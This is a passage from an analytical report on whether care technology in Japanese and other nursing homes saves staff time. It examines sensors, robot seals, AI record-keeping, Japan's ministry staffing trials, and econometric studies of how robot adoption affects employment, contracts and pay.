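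The study doesn't report how often the sensors gave false alarms, which could determine whether they save any time. Suppose a floor has 40 residents, and each resident's sensor gives one false alarm every two nights. Staff then answer 20 false alarms a night, which takes an hour at three minutes each. If the sensors replace four rounds a night in which a worker spends 30 seconds at each door, they save 80 minutes, for a net gain of 20 minutes across the whole floor.

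Suppose also that residents get up unsafely four times a night and the sensors catch every case. Five alarms in six would still be false, and a tired worker might start to answer them more slowly. Less sensitive sensors would raise fewer false alarms but could miss a fall. Even an accurate alarm can waste time if the resident was walking safely to the toilet.

*Enhancing Quality of Resident Care and Staff Efficiency Through Implementation of Sensors* says a similar system allows virtual bed checks, but this doesn't show whether a home needs fewer staff at night. *Can Technology Use Alleviate Workforce Needs in Finnish Assisted Living Services?* notes that there is little research on how night monitoring directly affects the workforce.

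### The robot seal

Companion robots have had larger trials than most care devices, but these have mainly measured effects on residents. PARO is a furry robot seal that moves its flippers, blinks and makes sounds when someone strokes or talks to it. *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (2017) reports a cluster-randomised trial with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian facilities. Nine facilities gave residents PARO for 15 minutes three times a week for ten weeks. Ten gave residents the same seal with its robotic features switched off, and nine continued with usual care.

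This trial's design is unusually good because the switched-off seal separates the effect of the robotics from that of a soft toy and a visit. PARO improved mood and agitation more than usual care did, but it outperformed the toy mainly at holding residents' attention. *The benefits of and barriers to using a social robot PARO* describes the trial's effect on dementia symptoms as statistically significant but modest. A home that wants calmer residents might get much of the benefit from a cheap plush seal.

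*A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect on staff by randomly assigning six Japanese group homes to offer PARO for one hour either once or three times a week. The analysis included 85 residents. After a month, the burden that staff attributed to residents' symptoms, scored from 0 to 60, had fallen by 2.8 points in the homes with three weekly sessions and risen by 0.5 in the others. This difference of 3.3 points was statistically significant, but the difference in the severity of the symptoms was not.

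The benefit to staff is uncertain for several reasons. All the homes had PARO, so the trial can't compare it with a toy or with nothing. A senior care worker scored the burden and would have known how often PARO was used. Residents in the once-a-week group started with more severe symptoms. The pandemic ended recruitment well short of the planned 147 people. One author works at the institute that developed PARO.

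A lower burden score could mean that a worker felt less worn down by shouting or wandering, which would improve the job, but the score doesn't measure time saved. Staff in the Japanese trial had to bring the robot seal out, stop anyone from keeping it to themselves and put it away. Even if each session freed one worker for the full hour, three sessions a week would save at most three hours.

In one Japanese test, a robot led exercises for 32 users of a care facility. The company that ran the test looked for labour savings but found no evidence that the robot reduced staff work. *ロボット介護機器の社会実装に向けたエビデンス基盤構築のための調査* (Japan Research Institute, 2025), a review of care technology for Japan's medical research agency, includes this result.

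### AI for notes and care plans

Record-keeping is easier to time than most care work, because software can log when a worker opens and finishes a note. Workers' own estimates are less reliable. A worker who dislikes typing may overestimate how much time a drafting tool saves and forget the minutes spent correcting its mistakes.

Many evaluations of AI in care planning nevertheless rely on such estimates. A review by the Japan Research Institute lists several tests with care managers, who assess older people's needs and arrange their services. In a 2019 test, 39 care managers used planning software and answered a questionnaire. The reported time to write a plan fell by about 40%, and about 80% felt less burdened. In a later test of a prototype, four out of five care managers thought it would shorten the work a little. The review describes no comparison group for either test.

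Another company counted the typing that its software saved at a day centre: 460 characters per document, or 18,000 a month. At 60 characters a minute, that is five hours a month, minus the time spent checking the drafts. The count is more useful than a general impression, though it comes from the software's maker. The software saves time for staff who write rehabilitation plans, so it adds no hours for washing and feeding unless the employer reorganises the work.

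Another problem is that any time home care workers save on their own notes comes in small pieces. If software saves two minutes on each of ten visits, the worker gains 20 minutes a day, but no single gap is long enough for another visit. The worker might talk with clients slightly longer or be less rushed on the road. A nursing home can combine these minutes more easily because the residents are in one building.

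A good trial would randomly assign teams to use the software or keep writing their own notes, then measure the total time spent writing and correcting notes. It would also have someone check the notes against what happened, because a tool that saves five minutes but leaves out the red patch on a resident's heel makes the care worse.

### Effects that few trials measure

The Japan Research Institute sorted care technologies into 18 categories and checked what developers, public bodies and others had tested. In the six categories considered here, little of this research concerns staff retention.

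| Technology | Effects on staff | Effects on older people | Retention and recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors in care facilities | Time and strain, after two to three months | Short tests, no clear effect | Untested |
| Sensors in private homes | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Companion devices | Strain, on differing scales; time saved on dementia care untested | Mood and behaviour, mostly in short tests | Untested |
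| Software that predicts falls | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Care-planning software | Time and strain, often by questionnaire | Untested | Untested |
| Training tools such as virtual reality | Untested in care workplaces | Untested | Untested |

The gap for private homes matters most to whether automation can scale, because so many older people live in them. In a private home, the alarm may go to a daughter who lives an hour away instead of a worker down the corridor.

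Manufacturers are involved in much of the research, including some university-led studies. *Evaluation of the HAL® lumbar type exoskeleton in long-term care* (Hofstetter, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports a German study whose plan had a co-author from Cyberdyne, the device's maker. The paper still reported an unflattering result, so a maker's involvement doesn't guarantee a favourable one. Tests that companies run themselves pose a greater risk, because the companies need not publish bad results.

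Injury claims, pain scores and mood questionnaires also do not measure pay or contracts. A trial could find that a hoist reduces back pain but miss that the employer used the saved time to cut guaranteed hours. Researchers could add hourly pay, contracted hours and residents per worker to the results with little extra work, because employers already hold these records.

Testing retention would require a larger trial. If 24% of staff leave each year, roughly the English rate, a trial would need about 720 workers in each group for a full year to reliably detect a fall to 18%. At 20 workers per home, that means at least 72 homes. Short trials can also lose the workers whose experience matters most, those who quit. Itoh and colleagues began with 25 care workers, but three quit their jobs during the eight-week trial, and the analysis covers only the 22 who stayed.

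## Japan's government trials of technology with fewer staff

Most trials of care devices keep staff numbers the same, but Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (MHLW) has asked volunteer homes to reorganise their work around sensors, headsets and helpers, and then to run with fewer care workers on duty. Officials use the results when they revise care fees and staffing rules, so the trials also affect homes that did not take part.

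### The 3:0.9 rule and the productivity supplement

Japanese care homes normally need one care worker or nurse for every three residents. Since 2024, one category of home, mostly private and fee-charging, may run with 0.9 workers for every three residents. To qualify, a home must use several kinds of technology and divide tasks between care workers and helpers, who prepare meals, clean and make beds but don't touch residents. A home with 60 residents could employ 18 full-time workers instead of 20. This 10% cut is about half of the 21% saving that Japan would need by 2040.

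The 2024 fee revision also created a productivity supplement with two levels. The lower level pays about ¥100 a month per resident to homes that set up a productivity committee and use at least one type of device. The higher level pays about ¥1,000 a month per resident to homes that combine bed sensors, headsets and record-keeping software, divide tasks and show results. A home with 60 residents would receive about ¥60,000 a month at the higher level, roughly a fifth of a care worker's average monthly pay. The home does not have to cut staff to receive this money, but cutting two posts under the 3:0.9 rule would save it about ten times as much.

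The government has separately relaxed night staffing requirements in steps since 2019. A nursing home of conventional layout with 26 to 60 residents can now average 1.6 night workers instead of two if it has sensors for every resident and meets other safety conditions.

### How workers in twelve homes spent their time

MHLW's March 2026 report describes a trial of the 3:0.9 rule in twelve homes. Staff logged their work minute by minute on five weekdays in summer 2025. Each home then took some workers "off the line", and staff logged their work again in two later rounds that ended in January 2026. The workers taken off the line waited in reserve or did only indirect work, but they could step in if several residents called at once. The ministry treated them as helpers outside the staffing count.

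| Minutes per eight-hour shift | Before | First round after | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct care | 227.0 | 246.9 | 252.3 |
| Records and coordination | 39.9 | 40.8 | 40.8 |
| Rounds and walking | 20.3 | 19.9 | 18.2 |
| Setting up and checking devices | 2.0 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Other indirect work | 105.7 | 78.7 | 75.3 |
| Breaks | 41.8 | 43.2 | 43.9 |
| Slack, ready for sudden needs | 24.3 | 27.8 | 28.1 |

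Time spent on direct care rose by 25 minutes a shift. The largest increase, nine minutes, was in a category that includes helping residents get up and go to bed, talking with them and listening to complaints. Almost all of the added time came from "other indirect work", which the off-line staff took over. Sensors and software seem to have contributed little, since time spent on rounds fell by only two minutes and time spent on record-keeping did not fall.

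Part of the gain also comes from how the ministry counted staff time. In the two later rounds, it counted off-line staff's time only when they were giving direct care. Nine homes reported their staffing with and without the excluded time, and excluding it reduced the counted workforce by about 5% on average. Even if the amount of direct care had not changed, dividing it by 5% fewer counted hours would have raised the average from 227 to about 239 minutes, which is roughly half of the reported gain.

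Four nursing homes in another part of the programme provide a comparison without this exclusion. They introduced sensors or headsets and reorganised indirect work, and direct care rose from 282.3 to 296.7 minutes. Staff breaks fell from 52.0 to 48.2 minutes over the same period, so some of the extra care time may have come from shorter breaks.

### Most homes never reached 3:0.9

Before the trial began, all twelve homes had more staff than the ordinary 3:1 rule requires, with an average of about 2.6 residents per worker. To reach 3.33 residents per worker, the average home would have had to cut its staff by more than a fifth. Only two homes exceeded three residents per worker, and only when the ministry left out the off-line staff's indirect work. When all staff were counted, four homes had more staff per resident at the end of the trial than at the start.

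| Home | Residents per worker before | After, counting everyone | After, without off-line work | What the manager reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryokuchi Park, Osaka | 2.90 | 2.92 | 3.36 | Less overtime, but staff divided over the change |
| Mizumoto Park, Tokyo | 2.51 | 2.95 | 3.34 | Less need for temporary workers |
| Shimizu, Shizuoka | 2.70 | 2.78 | 2.83 | One worker fewer, workload felt the same |
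| Kawasaki | 2.50 | 2.45 | 2.58 | One night worker instead of two, more falls |
| Kobe | 2.50 | 2.06 | 2.16 | Residents unhappy about changes to tea and snacks |
| Asago, Hyogo | 2.92 | 2.70 | Not given | Returned to the old system |

The trial is therefore weak evidence about running a home at 3:0.9. It mostly tested a different division of labour in homes that still had more staff than the law required. At the end, three of the twelve managers were preparing to apply for the relaxed ratio. Another, whose home had plenty of staff, planned to advertise that. Such homes have reasons other than the legal minimum to keep staffing high.

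### Effects on staff and residents

The staff survey covered 181 people. The share with low stress scores rose from 47% to 54%. By the last round, 40% felt that the workplace had become easier to work in, 19% disagreed, and the rest saw no change or couldn't say. Nearly a quarter thought their work had become less rewarding, and the same share thought the workplace had become less lively. On both questions, fewer people reported an improvement.

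Staff who felt that the workplace had improved most often credited the sensors. The other staff most often wanted better staff training (44%) and good helpers (41%), while 28% wanted sensors to reduce the burden of watching residents. More than half of all staff said that dividing tasks had given them more time for records and for breaks, but their logs show increases of only one and two minutes.

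Overtime fell from 7.10 hours a month in autumn 2024 to 6.58 in autumn 2025. The share of staff who worked ten or more hours of overtime fell from 22% to 17%, but the share who worked none also fell, from 41% to 36%. Annual leave taken rose from 6.18 days to an estimated 8.26, the most encouraging result for staff. The ministry extrapolated that estimate from part of a year, so it would be too high if staff took more leave in those months than in the rest of the year.

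Staff also rated the well-being of 548 residents on a five-question scale. The share in the top band fell from 31% to 20%, and the share in the bottom band rose from 5% to 11%. One manager suggested that different workers had judged the same residents differently. Another, at a home that was short of staff before the trial, thought that too few recreational activities might have lowered the scores.

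Changing raters could explain a shift in either direction, but there was also a fall in the ministry's night-monitoring trial, where the share in the top band fell from 27% to about 10% among 124 residents. Both trials ran from summer into winter, and frail people decline over several months, which could explain some of the fall. In the twelve homes, however, the share of residents in the most independent band for daily activities fell only from 52% to 47%. The ministry can't conclude that residents were as well off as before, which was one of its conditions for success.

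### What happened on the floor

The Kawasaki home cut its night staff from two workers to one. Some staff thought there had been slack at night, but one struggled when several call bells rang at once. Residents noticed that the home had fewer staff and tried not to be a burden. The manager reported more falls among residents who got up by themselves instead of calling, and thought their reluctance to bother staff might be the reason. The night worker also couldn't accompany a sick resident in an ambulance, so a relative would have to go. The home still planned to keep the new system.

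A time log wouldn't show this kind of decline as a problem. If a resident stops ringing the bell, the worker answers fewer calls, and the night shift looks more efficient.

Ryokuchi Park gave tasks such as finding bin bags and refilling shampoo to someone else, so direct care workers no longer had to stop to do them. They could sit with residents for longer, and some heard worries that residents had never mentioned before. The manager estimated that overtime across the home fell by 100 to 200 hours a month. Day staff liked the change, while experienced night staff resisted it for about three months.

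The Mizumoto Park home saved about an hour and a half a day by moving medicines around on a trolley, so that staff no longer walked back and forth to collect them. Residents began to pour their own tea, which one family welcomed as a way to keep residents active. The home used some of the time saved for clubs. Managers had agreed in advance to drop any change that didn't work, and staff became more willing to suggest improvements after their early complaints led to action.

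At Asago, by contrast, one worker had to do nearly all the indirect work and became overloaded. Another was sometimes alone on the floor, and a resident at risk of falling stood up from a wheelchair. The home went back to its old routine because it didn't have enough staff to continue. At another home, near Tokyo, the extra monitoring devices did not arrive in time, and staff were unhappy about the plan to reduce their numbers.

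These accounts come mainly from managers, who may see more benefit than their staff. The ministry's analysis of 222 survey responses found that people in senior positions gave more positive answers about morale than ordinary workers did.

### Less care at night as a gain

During the day, the ministry wanted staff to spend a larger share of their time on direct care, but in the night trials it took a fall in direct care and rounds to mean that staff could look after more people.

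In the two nursing homes in the 2025 night trial, direct care and rounds fell from 291.1 to 188.8 minutes per ten-hour shift. Help with toileting accounted for 48 of the 102 minutes saved. Rounds accounted for only 11, although sensors are supposed to replace routine rounds. Workers spent 48 more minutes on miscellaneous indirect work, 30 more on breaks and 18 more on records.

Some of the lost care was probably unnecessary, such as waking residents to check a pad, and several managers mentioned residents sleeping better. But the log would also show less care if a worker took longer to reach someone who needed the toilet, or didn't go at all.

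The ministry combined results from ten nursing homes over three years to estimate how many residents one night worker could cover if every bed had sensors. The average was 1.32 times the usual number, but results varied widely from year to year.

| Year of trial | Nursing homes | Average change in residents per night worker | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | +61% | +40% to +88% |
| 2024 | 5 | +6% | −25% to +31% |
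| 2025 | 2 | +54% | +44% to +64% |

The method also differed between homes. In six of the ten, one worker took on more residents while a colleague stood by to help. The calculation included the minutes the colleague spent on care and rounds, but not the time spent waiting. In the other four, each worker kept the same number of residents, and the ministry used the fall in minutes per resident to calculate how many more the worker could have covered. One home cut this time from 7.6 to 4.6 minutes, so the ministry calculated that a worker there could cover 64% more residents, although no worker there actually looked after the extra residents.

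A comparison of health facilities for older people, which provide rehabilitation and nursing, gives a more modest result. A night worker spent about 46 minutes on rounds without sensors and about 29 minutes with sensors on every bed. The 17-minute difference is plausible and useful, but it is less than 3% of a ten-hour shift.

Some sensors also failed. One resident sat up without setting off the alarm. Another alarm worked, but the worker checked the camera, saw no movement and went to help someone else. A colleague later found the resident sitting on the floor beside the bed. One group home thought a resident had fallen after being distracted by the newly installed device.

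The ministry's overtime figures for the night trial can't be right. They give an average of 136.86 hours a month in autumn 2025, although 100 of the 124 staff worked less than five hours of overtime. For that average to be correct, the 14 people in the highest band would have had to work almost 1,200 hours each, and a month has at most 744 hours. The error doesn't affect the time logs, but it suggests that nobody checked the tables closely.

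### Voice-entered records and home care

Two homes with 18 surveyed staff tested software that turns speech into care records. Time spent on records and coordination fell from 42.5 to 31.4 minutes a shift. Direct care rose at first but ended where it began, at about 219 minutes, so the saved time didn't go to hands-on care. Assessment and care planning took six more minutes, and miscellaneous indirect work took 13 more.

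Managers still saw benefits besides any time saved. Workers who had been looking down at a tablet now looked at the residents, who found it easier to start a conversation. Staff could also dictate a note while they cleared up after a meal. Dictation took effort because workers had to compose a clear sentence in their heads. One home wrote model phrases for common symptoms. Some staff still preferred to type.

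Of the 18 workers, the number with low stress scores fell from seven to five (39% to 28%), but the number with the highest scores also fell, from three to one (17% to 6%). Thirteen felt that their workplace had become easier to work in, a much better result than in the twelve-home trial.

The programme has done less in home care. In 2025, eleven home-visit and day services tested technology for work such as record-keeping, and a separate, smaller group tested AI meant to reduce workloads and maintain the quality of care. These groups are too small to show how much time AI would save across home care, though they can reveal practical problems. For 2026, MHLW planned to recruit ten home-visit providers to test whether renting equipment for clients' homes makes care workers more productive.

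### From the 2023 trials to the 2026 report

MHLW's March 2025 report covers an earlier trial of the 3:0.9 rule in nine homes, three of which had also taken part in 2023. Off-line staff in that trial were "supporters" who waited to help. In the trial covered by the 2026 report, they could also spend the shift on indirect work. This change better reflects how a home with real helpers would run, but it makes the two trials hard to compare.

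The three homes from 2023 had kept many of their changes. One in Yokohama had cut its night staff from four to two, each covering two floors, although its sensors sometimes responded late. One in Kawaguchi had replaced two daily handover meetings of 20 to 30 minutes with a chat application. It had also bought a trolley for everything needed for toileting, and its manager said the trolley alone had a larger effect than expected.

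The third home, in Munakata, reported that sensors had saved 120 minutes a night across two floors and spared staff about 5,000 steps. It also began cleaning its bathroom with a foam sprayer, which halved the time and took one worker instead of two. The home then joined the twelve homes in the 2026 report. After three years of trials, it had 2.91 residents per worker, still within the ordinary 3:1 rule. Its manager found the work more efficient but saw no reduction in overtime, and planned to qualify for the higher productivity supplement before applying for the 3:0.9 ratio.

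Munakata's experience suggests that time savings can last without shrinking the workforce. New residents, hospital stays and growing frailty used up some of the saved time. A home that saves two hours at night also can't easily use them for baths or meals, which happen during the day.

### Volunteers, weekdays and borrowed equipment

The homes in the 2026 report were not typical. The ministry first approached homes that had registered as test sites or taken part before, then, if it needed more, asked trade bodies and manufacturers to suggest others. It looked for homes already committed to improving productivity. Even in these homes, several managers struggled to persuade their staff, so an average home would probably find the change harder.

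None of the trials had a control group. A home's workload can change between July and December because of infections, deaths, new residents or year-end cleaning. The ministry could control for this by recruiting 40 homes and randomly assigning 20 to start in autumn and 20 to start the following spring. The second group would show what happens over the winter without the change, and every home would still get the equipment.

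The time logs also cover only weekdays. The manager in Kawasaki said that staffing was lowest on Sunday evenings and that this led to overtime, so the trial missed the hours when the new system was under the most strain.

The programme paid for the loan of new devices and removed them afterwards, so managers didn't have to decide whether the savings justified the price. One manager whose home already had its own equipment still couldn't say whether the hours saved were worth the investment. The ministry also didn't report care workers' pay, and statistical studies have not established that technology raises it.

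The survey tables include only staff who answered in all three rounds, so anyone who quit during the trial is missing. The last round came two to three months after the change, which is enough time for staff to get used to a headset but too little to find out whether fewer of them quit.

### The dispute over nights in dementia group homes

In November 2026, the ministry proposed changing night staffing in dementia group homes and drew objections. These homes divide residents into units of up to nine people, normally with one worker per unit at night. The ministry had run its night trials partly to decide whether to extend relaxed staffing to more types of home.

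In the 2025 trial, five group homes tested whether a worker could take a proper break while a colleague in another unit watched the sensors for both units. They didn't test a whole night with fewer workers, and at one home an extra person on duty waited in the corridor during breaks. The share of workers who got at least 60 minutes of unbroken rest rose from 41% to 62%, which improved the job without a cut in staff.

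The managers' comments support some of the objections to having fewer workers at night. In some buildings, the units were too far apart for a colleague to arrive quickly. Some workers were anxious about helping residents they didn't know. One manager thought using sensors to cut staff was very difficult, but using them to protect breaks was fairly easy.

The average workload would not rule out one worker for two units, but two residents could need help at the same time. By the trial's last round, direct care and checks on residents took about 140 minutes of a ten-hour shift in one unit, so two units would take 280. Direct care alone would occupy the worker for about 36% of the night, compared with 18% in a single unit, so if a resident got up at a random moment, there would be more than a one in three chance that the worker was already helping someone else. A sensor would report the movement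 at once, but the worker would still have to leave one person to reach the other.

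## Statistical studies of nursing homes that adopted robots

Managers at most Japanese nursing homes with care robots decided for themselves what to buy and whom to hire, outside any ministry trial. Economists have used surveys of these homes to study whether robots change how many people the homes employ, on what contracts and at what pay.

### Why adopters differ from other homes

In a 2017 national survey, the 223 nursing homes with robots employed 47.7 care workers on average, and the 634 without robots employed 40.4. This 18% difference does not measure the effect of the robots, because the two groups also differed in other ways. Eggleston and colleagues, who analysed the survey, found that homes with robots had more residents (71 against 67) and slightly more severe cases. These homes were also more likely to have a human resources manager (68% against 58%) and to be trying to improve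 pay to keep staff (59% against 45%). A well-run home with spare money may buy robots and hire more people without either decision causing the other.

The bias can also run in the opposite direction. A home may buy bed sensors because it can't find night staff, and robots would then appear alongside low staffing in survey data.

Researchers can adjust for differences between homes that a survey measures, such as size, residents' needs and local unemployment. After these adjustments, homes with robots had 4% more care workers, which could be due to chance, and 7% more nurses. But no survey measures everything that affects staffing, such as how good a manager is at recruiting.

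### Subsidies as a substitute for a lottery

If the government gave out robot vouchers by lottery, researchers could compare all the homes that won with all the homes that lost, whether or not the winners used their vouchers. Managers' choices about buying robots would then not distort the comparison. An instrumental variable substitutes for such a lottery. It must make some homes more likely to buy robots and affect their staffing in no other way.

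From 2015, some of Japan's 47 prefectures subsidised nursing homes' purchases of care robots, typically paying half the price, up to ¥100,000 per robot in 2017. Eggleston and colleagues used these subsidies in their study, dividing the number of robots each prefecture planned to subsidise by its number of nursing homes. This ratio ranged from 0 to 1.16 and averaged 0.21. One more planned robot per home was associated with an increase of 43 percentage points in the chance that a home had a robot.

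Suppose two prefectures have 100 similar homes each, and one plans to subsidise 50 robots while the other plans none. About 21 more homes in the first prefecture would then have robots. Suppose also that the first prefecture's homes employ 6% more care workers on average. If robots caused the whole difference, it must come from those 21 homes, so each of them gained about 28% more care workers.

This calculation multiplies any error by almost five. If half of the 6% came from something else, such as a local habit of hiring part-timers, the true effect would be 14%.

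The subsidy plans predict adoption well, with a test statistic of 73 against the usual minimum of 10. No statistical test can prove that the plans affected staffing only through robots. Eggleston and colleagues argue that this is plausible because robot subsidies were a small part of a budget that the central government reviewed, and because labour markets were similar in prefectures with and without the subsidies.

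The appendix to Eggleston and colleagues' May 2026 working paper describes a weakness in this argument. Municipalities begin their plans by asking nursing homes which robots they intend to buy. If homes that are about to hire are also more likely to want robots, the plans partly reflect the managers' choices that the method is supposed to exclude. The checks on whether prefectures were similar also had little statistical power, since one tested 20 characteristics with only 47 prefectures.

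### More workers on less secure contracts

The instrumental-variable estimates are much larger than those from the adjusted comparison.

| Staff | Adjusted comparison | Instrumental variable | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All care workers | +4% | +28% | +13% to +42% |
| All nurses | +7% | +39% | +14% to +63% |
| All employees | +6% | +26% | +5% to +46% |
| Regular care workers | +3% | −8% | −32% to +16% |
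| Non-regular care workers | +8% | +106% | +73% to +139% |

The percentages here treat differences in logarithms as percentage changes, as the paper does. This approximation is accurate only for small changes. The paper describes its estimate for non-regular care workers as a doubling, but the estimate means nearly three times as many.

All of the growth was among non-regular staff, who have fixed-term or part-time contracts with fewer benefits. The average home had about 30 regular and 12 non-regular care workers, so doubling the non-regular staff would add about 12 people. The number of regular care workers didn't change significantly, but the estimate is also consistent with a fall of more than a quarter, so the study can't rule out that homes replaced regular workers with non-regular ones.

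It also can't show whether residents received more hours of care, because the survey didn't record how long people worked. If the 12 additional workers each worked 20 hours a week, they would supply 240 hours, as much as six full-time workers. Losing six of the 30 regular workers would cancel the gain, and a loss of that size is within the interval. Eggleston and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on full-time equivalent staffing may be neutral.

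The finances also suggest that total hours rose by less than the headcount. At the average care worker's hourly pay of ¥965, those 12 part-time workers would cost about ¥12 million a year. The study found no significant effect of robots on revenue growth, and a subsidy of at most ¥100,000 per robot would pay for very little of that cost. To cover the rest, a home would have had to save on other staff, cut other spending or use its reserves.

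Part-time contracts aren't necessarily worse for the people who hold them. In the 2021 version of the study, Eggleston and colleagues noted that more than 60% of non-regular nurses and care workers in long-stay nursing homes did not want regular posts. Shorter shifts could bring in parents or older people who would otherwise not work in care. But if a manager splits one secure full-time job into two insecure ones, headcount rises even though the jobs are worse.

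### The result depends on one adjustment

The working paper's appendix shows how the instrumental-variable estimates change as the researchers adjust for more differences between homes. The numbers are differences in logarithms, so 0.28 means a difference of roughly 28%. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Adjusted for | All care workers | Regular | Non-regular |
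|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.47 | −0.52 | −0.21 |
| Prefecture | −0.11 | −0.29 | +0.57* |
| Prefecture and fixed features of the home | −0.05 | −0.49* | +0.94* |
| The same, plus residents at each care level | +0.28* | −0.19 | +1.42* |
| Everything | +0.28* | −0.08 | +1.06* |

The increase in care workers appears only after the researchers adjust for the number of residents at each level of need. Without that adjustment, the estimated change is close to zero for care workers overall and a significant fall of nearly 40% for regular ones.

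The adjustment is reasonable, because a home with more residents needs more staff. With it, homes with robots had 28% more care workers than homes without robots that had similar residents. But if robots changed how many residents a home accepted, the adjustment would hide part of their effect. The researchers used a separate survey to check whether the mix of care levels changed within a year of adoption and found no significant change, but this check doesn't cover the number of residents. The estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests, because this one adjustment moved it from −5% to +28%.

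The shift towards non-regular workers is more robust, since it appears in every version except the one with no adjustments.

Eggleston and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the adjusted comparison gives a smaller effect because homes that struggle to recruit are more likely to buy robots. The instrumental variable also measures the effect only in homes that bought a robot because of the subsidy, and these homes may have responded unusually strongly. The instrument could also be flawed, and the data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The 28% estimate is therefore better evidence that robots did not cause large job losses than that they created jobs on this scale.

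Nobody has repeated the analysis for another year. The survey can't follow individual homes over time, and subsidies were too weak an instrument for adoption in 2016, when too few prefectures offered them, and in 2018, when most did. Using the 2016 subsidy plans to predict adoption in 2017 gives an estimate of 32% more care workers, but it relies on the same homes and staff numbers as the original analysis, so it is not an independent test.

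### Mostly sensors

Japan's definition of a care robot includes devices that most people wouldn't call robots. In the 2017 survey, 26% of homes had at least one care robot, and some had several kinds.

| Type | Share of homes |
|---|---|
| Monitoring robots, mostly bed pads and cameras | 14.9% |
| Transfer aids, worn by staff or free-standing | 7.7% |
| Mobility robots, including toileting and bathing aids | 5.3% |
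| Communication robots | 2.8% |

The results therefore mainly concern sensors that help staff watch residents. Unsurprisingly, these sensors didn't replace many workers, since someone still has to go to the resident.

The researchers also estimated the effect of each type of robot separately, but they had only one instrument for all the types. Each calculation therefore attributes the whole effect of the subsidies to a single type, which makes the estimates largest for rare types. The estimate for transfer aids, taken literally, would mean that they multiply a home's non-regular care workers by 19. We can't tell from these estimates whether lifting machines affect jobs differently from sensors.

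### Retention and migrant workers

About 32% of the homes said keeping staff was a problem. The instrumental-variable estimate is that robots reduced that share by 26 percentage points, with an interval from 2 to 50. The adjusted comparison shows a fall of less than two points, which could easily be due to chance.

The larger estimate would mean that robots almost eliminated the problem, which seems implausible, and it is based on managers' opinions. Around 15% of care workers actually left in a year. Robots were estimated to lower that figure by four percentage points, but the interval runs from a 20-point fall to an 11-point rise, which is too wide to confirm or contradict the managers. If it held up, better retention would still be the most useful result in the study, since homes that keep their workers need to recruit fewer when workers are scarce.

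Homes with robots were more likely than homes without them to employ foreign workers (21% against 14%) and to plan to hire them (41% against 30%). Managers evidently don't treat robots and foreign workers as alternatives. A home short of staff may try both, and one with a human resources manager may be better at arranging both.

The instrumental-variable estimate is that robots reduced a nursing home's chance of employing foreign workers by four percentage points, with a confidence interval from a 30-point fall to a 22-point rise. Eggleston and colleagues conclude that the link does not appear to be causal, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect in either direction.

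### What happened to pay

The 2021 version reported that robots reduced regular nurses' monthly pay by about 22%, or ¥76,000 on an average of about ¥346,000. Care workers' pay was 3% to 6% lower and managers' pay was 18% higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Eggleston and colleagues suggested that nurses earned less because they worked fewer night shifts, or because more of them worked part-time. Some nurses might welcome either change despite the lower pay. But the survey recorded monthly pay and not hours, so its data can't show whether nurses worked less or earned less for the same work.

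The version published in a journal in August 2026 doesn't estimate the effect of robots on pay. It reports only average pay, which was almost identical for care workers in homes with and without robots. Nurses' average pay was 1.6% higher in homes with robots, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers no longer present a pay cut as a main finding, but the appendix to their May 2026 working paper still estimates that robots lowered nurses' monthly pay by 24% (27 log points).

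The appendix reports a 3% fall in care workers' monthly pay, with an interval from a 12% fall to a 7% rise. This is evidence against a large pay rise, but a small one is possible. A large fall was already unlikely because many care workers earned little more than the minimum wage.

The 2021 version also reports that wages fell by 7.7 percentage points as a share of revenue. That is hard to reconcile with 26% more employees unless the additional staff worked few hours, other staff lost hours or pay, or revenue rose. Nurses' lower pay could explain only a small part of the fall, since only eight of the average home's 80 employees were nurses. If the fall is real, the typical job in a home with robots may provide fewer hours than before, which matters to workers who need a full-time income.

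### Following homes over time

For *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024) surveyed Japanese homes between 2020 and 2022, asking which robots each home had and which tasks the robots performed. Surveying the same homes more than once let them see whether staffing changed when a home acquired robots, which the 2017 survey could not show.

Homes that adopted robots employed more people and had better retention, and the link was strongest for monitoring robots and non-regular care workers. Lee and colleagues also found that robots took over a growing share of particular tasks, while care workers moved towards work that needs a "human touch". Homes with robots used restraints less, and their residents had fewer pressure sores. These results are encouraging because they suggest that homes spent some of the saved time on residents. A sensor that alerts staff when someone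 gets up also gives them less reason to restrain a resident who might fall.

None of this establishes that the robots were the cause. A new manager might buy sensors, train staff to prevent pressure sores and recruit part-timers in the same year. The surveys also cover the pandemic, when infections and visiting bans changed both staffing and care. Lee and colleagues controlled for Covid and for the characteristics of homes and their areas, but not for everything a new manager might do. The later surveys have better information about what the robots did, but the 2017 study is better designed to isolate a cause. Its instrumental variable is open to doubt, however.

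Both studies found that homes with robots did not have fewer workers and that job growth was concentrated in non-regular jobs. Because the studies were done in the same country and have three researchers in common, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

### Evidence from other countries

Few countries outside Japan have enough care robots for a study of this kind. Eggleston and colleagues found that earlier research, in Japan and elsewhere, consists mostly of interviews, site visits, reviews and average adoption rates. The closest foreign evidence on jobs comes from factories.

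Studies of individual manufacturers generally find that firms with robots produce more and employ more people, but spend a smaller share of their income on labour and employ fewer production workers. Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2021) studied Spanish firms over 27 years and found that the better-performing firms were the most likely to buy robots, and that they then created jobs. Their competitors may have lost jobs as a result, which a study of adopters alone would miss. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) studied local labour markets in the United States and found that robots reduced both employment and wages. Chung and Lee applied the same method and found that the effect on employment later became positive.

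Nursing homes differ from factories in ways that limit the comparison. A Japanese nursing home that is nearly full and charges a fixed fee has little room to grow, so it is less likely than a factory to take business from competitors or to create jobs by expanding. American nursing homes are more often for-profit and part of chains, so their managers might use the same sensors to cut staff.

### The Fiscal System Council's objection

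Japan's finance ministry takes a less favourable view of care technology. The Fiscal System Council, which advises the finance minister, submitted its recommendations for the next budget on 20 November 2026. Fukushi Shimbun's *介護報酬改定で実態に応じた適正化を* (2026), a welfare newspaper report, describes the council's position that surveys so far have found no statistically significant link between introducing care technology and either higher productivity or higher wages.

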